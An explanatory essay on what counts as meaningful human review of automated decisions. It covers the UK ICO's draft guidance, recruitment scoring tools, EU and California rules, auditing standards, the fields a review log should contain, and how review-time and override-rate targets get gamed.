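The list is not exhaustive and contains no number of seconds or percentage. The organisation should apply the list to every decision about a person and record how the reviewer was involved. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked cases have had no human involvement. So a blind second review of 500 out of 10,000 cases can't replace the first review, though it is a good way to measure it.

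One example in the ICO's draft is too lenient. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a certain number of times, and a manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement but doesn't describe the review. If the manager only confirms that the number of late arrivals is over the limit, they have repeated the software's calculation, like a Cigna doctor comparing two codes. The manager would add something the software couldn't by finding out, for example, that the trains weren't running that week.

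#### Is the guidance final?

Apparently not yet. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the ICO planned to publish the final version that summer. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still describes its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Until the new text is final, the ICO is keeping its previous guidance available. (A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, but its reports still use the old initials.)

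The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, expected the ICO to publish the code in 2026, but Mondaq doesn't expect it to take effect before 2027. The code will carry more weight than the guidance, because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases.

#### When the review is real but the software is bad

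A caseworker could satisfy every point on the ICO's list and still rely on software that nobody has tested. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) argues that this gap is covered by an older rule of British public law, which requires officials to take reasonable steps to get the information they need for a decision. In a 1970s case on this rule, an education secretary had ordered the council in Tameside to go ahead with a plan to abolish its grammar schools. He doubted that the council could select grammar school pupils in time, since teachers were threatening not to cooperate. But he hadn't established whether it could manage without them, and he lost in the House of Lords.

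Huq thinks that officials who rely heavily on a recommendation should also have to find out whether the system is suitable and reliable. In a benefits office, this would presumably include the system's error rate, which nobody can learn from the override rate.

The rule may not be very strict in practice. Courts normally let a public authority decide how much to find out, and intervene only if no reasonable authority would have been satisfied with what it found. Paul Craig, an administrative law scholar whom Huq cites, questions whether this standard is enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where important rights are at stake. Huq answers that the existing standard is adequate, because once an authority depends on an AI system, information about the system's reliability may become essential to a rational decision.

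### Green candidates and red candidates

The ICO published a report on recruitment software on the same day as its draft guidance. The report draws on voluntary contact with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

Many of the tools score how well applicants suit a job. In the ICO's case study, the tool marks each applicant red, amber or green, and the recruiting manager can also read the applicant's answers. The manager was trained to review all the scores. In practice, the manager concentrates on the greens, looks at some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked to reject each applicant.

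The same manager, using the same screen, gives the greens a real review. An average for the whole process would hide this, as the invented figures below show. For simplicity, they assume a tool with only two colours.

| Score | Applicants | Time on each | Manager departed from the score | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 100 | 6 minutes | 30 | 30% |
| Red | 400 | 5 seconds | 0 | 0% |
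| All | 500 | 76 seconds on average | 30 | 6% |

Eighty percent of the applicants got five seconds each and had no chance of an interview. The bottom row still looks acceptable, because an average adult can read about 300 words in 76 seconds and 6% is more than ten times the override rate in the Polish job centres. The employer's log would show the problem immediately if someone calculated the figures separately for each score, much as the German judges in the SCHUFA case looked at what happened to people with low scores.

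The red cases could have been easy, as the employer might argue, if the tool marked people red for lacking a licence that the job legally requires, since a reviewer can confirm that at a glance. Under the ICO's draft, software that automatically applies a simple rule set by a person isn't making a decision. Its example is a shop's software that rejects a type of payment card the shop doesn't accept. A score for how "adaptable" someone seems is different, because the software is evaluating the person. The employer's argument is circular if its only evidence that the red cases were easy is that the software marked them red.

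#### Reviewing everyone or admitting that nobody did

According to the ICO, employers can lawfully either review every applicant properly or accept that the software makes some of the decisions and provide the safeguards.

With the figures above, giving each red applicant six minutes would take 40 hours. If the employer instead told all 400 that software had rejected them and offered a human review, and 5% asked for one, the reviews would take two hours. This would be more honest than pretending to review each applicant in five seconds, but it would help only applicants who ask. As with insurance appeals, the people who contest a decision may not be those with the strongest cases, and someone who has applied for 30 jobs may not bother to contest any rejections.

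Employers may also not realise that they have to choose. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. The organisations were describing their own practices, and most of the employers in the recruitment report had also believed that people were making the decisions.

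In its assessment, the ICO notes that only 1% of British businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024, and that many others call their systems "decision support". It infers that true automated decision-making is rare because many systems keep some human involvement. The recruitment report gives good reason to doubt this inference, which doesn't quite allow for the possibility that some human involvement may amount to a glance. The report doesn't provide a better estimate, though, because its 30 or so volunteers can't represent the whole economy.

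### The EU and California

EU law still restricts solely automated decisions more tightly than British law does. In the EU, a company generally needs the person's explicit consent, a contract that makes the decision necessary, or a law that authorises it.

The EU's data protection regulators adopted guidelines on these decisions in 2018, which Binns and Gallo summarise together with the ICO's guidance of the time. Reviewers must check the recommendation and not "routinely" apply it. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and should consider all the input data as well as other factors. The guidelines' example of fake involvement is someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, so frequent agreement is again only part of the test.

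In March 2025 the Dutch regulator consulted on advice about making human intervention meaningful, in which it treated time pressure as a factor that can affect a review. In its best-known case, it fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for automatically suspending and deactivating drivers' accounts, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Uber has appealed. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*, which evidently describes the same fine without naming the company, reports that no human assessment took place. The regulator therefore didn't have to judge any reviewer's speed.

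The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for recruitment and for deciding on public benefits. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The duties apply to these uses from 2 December 2027.

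The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and organisations using them must normally keep the logs for at least six months. It sets detailed minimum contents for the logs only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use started and ended and who verified the result. For a recruitment or benefits tool, the Act doesn't expressly require a record of when the reviewer opened the file. Six months may also be too short. The Cigna refusals in ProPublica's article date from 2022, and the trial isn't due until November 2027.

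California's privacy regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses that use automated tools for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on those tools. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the tool's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If no reviewer meets all three conditions, the business must tell people that it uses the tool and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

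A required review time or override rate would be easier to enforce than any of this, and companies might welcome the certainty. In a survey that the ICO cites, 34% of larger British firms named regulatory compliance as one of the main barriers to adopting AI. But a minimum time that suits a 100-page file would be far too long for two diagnosis codes, and any required override rate would be too high for some systems and too low for others.

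It makes more sense for each organisation to set its own expectations before anyone has seen the results. The ICO's audit toolkit already suggests documenting a target accuracy and an acceptable margin of error for the software, and recommends giving reviewers manageable caseloads. An office could add an expected override rate. If a random check has found that the software is wrong in 2% of cases, and the office expects its reviewers to catch 80% of those errors without making any false overrides, the rate should be about 1.6%. A reviewer who overrode 0.1% or 10% of several thousand similar cases would then be worth a closer look.

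### What financial auditors accept as proof

Financial auditors have a similar problem with management review controls. At a typical company, a manager compares each month's spending with the budget, looks into anything odd and signs the report. An auditor has to decide whether this check would catch a serious mistake in the accounts.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, warned in a 2013 alert that confirming somebody signed off a review provides little or no evidence that the review worked. The auditor also needs to consider what the reviewer was comparing, how large a difference would lead to an investigation, how the reviewer resolved any differences, and whether the figures in the report were reliable.

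For example, a manager expects an electricity bill of about $50,000 a month and investigates any bill that differs from that by more than $5,000. In March the bill is $58,000, so the auditor can look for the manager's email to the supplier, the explanation and any correction. In April the bill is $51,000 and the manager signs it without a query. The signature alone doesn't show that the manager checked the bill, but the auditor can compare the bill with the expected amount and confirm that there was nothing to investigate. An auditor has to look at the underlying figures to judge a month without a query, and the same is true of a case without an override.

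The board's auditing standard also ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they normally provide. Asking people what they do provides the least and is never enough by itself. Watching them do it provides more, inspecting the documents more still, and performing the check again the most.

In a benefits office, the caseworker's claim that they always read the bank statement would be the weakest evidence. Watching the caseworker would show that they know how to do it, at least when an auditor is in the room. A note such as "£400 deposit from old landlord, not income" shows that somebody read that statement. Deciding the case again shows whether the result was right. Uber's account of its Kraków team is a self-report, so it is also the weakest kind of evidence, as are the survey answers from the 84% of organisations that said they check their AI's outputs.

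The accounting approach only partly applies here. Auditors can ignore differences too small to matter to investors. The cleaner's £280 a month is a tiny part of the agency's budget, but she may need it to pay her rent, so an office shouldn't set an amount below which nobody has to check.

### What a review log needs to contain

Many of the disputes in earlier sections were about information that nobody had recorded or that the public couldn't see. The table lists the fields that would let an outsider calculate review times and override rates fairly.

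| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every output the system gave for the case, with the software version | Shows corrections made by changing the data and running the system again |
| Whether the case went to a reviewer at all | Keeps unreviewed cases out of the override rate |
| The score or recommendation the reviewer saw | Allows separate figures for reds and greens |
| When the reviewer opened and decided the case, and any long gaps | Gives the handling time and shows how uncertain it is |
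| Which documents the reviewer opened | Shows whether they could have seen the error |
| Whether the reviewer signed a batch, and how many cases it contained | Prevents a false time per case |
| What the reviewer did (accepted, reworded, changed the outcome, asked for information or passed it on) | Lets readers apply their own definition of an override |
| The reason, for agreements as well as overrides | Gives the reviewer a way to show a genuine assessment |
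| A code for each reviewer | Shows whether one person makes all the overrides |
| The type of case and a measure of its difficulty | Allows comparisons between similar cases |
| Later appeals and second checks, with the reasons for any change | Provides evidence about whether the decision was right |

The ICO's toolkit recommends logging overrides and the reasons for them, and also recording what reviewers considered when they made their final decisions. The second record is important when a system is accurate, because a careful reviewer might then override only 0.5% of its outputs, and a log that explains only overrides would leave out the other 99.5% of the reviewer's work.

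Office software often loses this information. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* describes a typical case in which an AI agent drafts a reply to a customer and proposes a refund, and a reviewer edits the wording and changes the amount. Many programs save only the final text, so nobody can tell what the agent proposed or what the reviewer changed. They may also not distinguish a reviewer who chose not to decide from one who never got round to it. The protocol's log would keep each change with the reason for it, and nobody could delete an entry. The protocol is a working draft from Brightbeam AI, a company that presumably hopes to benefit from its use, but the gaps it describes are real.

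Utah didn't keep the text of denied search warrant requests, so researchers could look for approvals that should have been refusals (missed errors, in the override formula) but not for refusals that should have been approvals (false overrides).

A complete log records almost everything an employee does at their desk, so managers can use it to pressure individuals as easily as an auditor can use it to test the process. An office could reduce this risk by giving the auditor codes instead of names and by not using the click records to set pay.

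### How targets distort the figures

Review times and override rates become less informative once a manager or regulator rewards a particular figure, because people find ways to produce it. This problem is often called Goodhart's law. The examples below are invented, but the incentives resemble those at naviHealth, which allegedly limited departures from the software's predictions, and at Cigna, which reportedly used a dashboard to reward speed.

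#### Waiting out the clock

After bad publicity, an office decides that every review must last at least 60 seconds, and its software disables the "approve" button until then. One caseworker opens ten claims in separate tabs, one every two seconds. He approves the first after 70 seconds, then another every two seconds. The log shows ten reviews of 70 seconds each, or 700 seconds of work, but only 88 seconds have passed.

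An auditor can catch this by comparing the recorded total with the time that actually passed. Dividing 88 seconds by ten claims gives 8.8 seconds each. If the software allows only one open claim at a time, the caseworker can look at his phone for a minute instead. His review times will then cluster just above 60 seconds, whether the file has two pages or 40, and the list of opened documents will be short.

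A better policy is for the office to calculate a minimum reading time privately and use it to choose cases for a second check, rather than enforce it. Reviewers have less reason to wait for a limit if waiting doesn't protect them, so the logged times remain useful.

#### Token overrides

Suppose a regulator required reviewers to override at least 2% of outputs. An office makes 10,000 decisions a year, its software gets 50 of them wrong, and its reviewers catch all 50. That is an override rate of 0.5%, so they need another 150 overrides to comply. If they change the outcome in 150 cases that were right, the office ends the year with 150 wrong decisions, compared with the 50 it would have had without any review.

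More likely, the reviewers would protect the claimants by making harmless changes, such as rewording a letter, or raising an award by a penny and lowering it again the next day. The override rate would then no longer measure anything.

The countermeasure is to check a sample of the overrides as well as the agreements. In this example, only 50 of the 200 overrides (25%) corrected an error. The log should also separate changes of wording from changes of outcome and record how much money was involved. It also helps to check the dates of the overrides, because reviewers with a quota often make up the shortfall in the last week of the month.

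A maximum override rate causes the opposite problem. If managers criticise caseworkers for overriding too much, they may hide their overrides by correcting the data and running the software again. This is another reason to keep every version of the output.

#### Pasted reasons

If reviewers have to explain every decision, some will write "reviewed all documents, agree with recommendation" once and paste it 500 times. Software can easily find identical sentences, but some repetition is innocent. Many refusals have the same reason, and a caseworker who has found a clear way to state it has no need to vary the wording.

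Searching for repeated reasons also works less well now that a reviewer can ask a language model to write a different one for each case. If the model can read the file, its reasons may mention the right documents. The text would then show that software had processed the file twice, but not whether the reviewer had read it.

It helps to ask the reviewer for something short and specific, such as the one fact in the file that best supports the decision and the page it is on. The auditor can then compare the answer with the documents. If the caseworker's reason for refusing the cleaner's claim was "income of £1,640, over the limit", the caseworker copied the software's mistake. An auditor can also pick five cases from the previous day and ask the reviewer to talk through them. A reviewer who read the files may not remember every claim, but can usually explain at least a few with the documents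 at hand.

Seeded cases are harder to game, because a reviewer can't catch a planted error by pasting in a reason or waiting a minute. The ICO's toolkit lists "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information as an option. But if bonuses depend on the results, reviewers will warn each other when they spot a test.

#### Passing on the difficult cases

A speed target gives reviewers a reason to pass slow cases to colleagues. A reviewer can spend a minute on a complicated claim and then send it to a colleague, who needs another 14 minutes to finish it. The first reviewer's average improves and the colleague's gets worse, although the colleague did nearly all the work. If the office counts only the time spent by the person who made the final decision, the first reviewer's minute isn't recorded.

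The office can avoid this by adding up everyone's time on a claim, from the first opening to the final decision, and reporting how often each person passes cases on. A high referral rate isn't necessarily bad, because a new employee who refers every unclear bank statement to someone with more experience may be doing what the office needs. A target for referrals would soon stop this.
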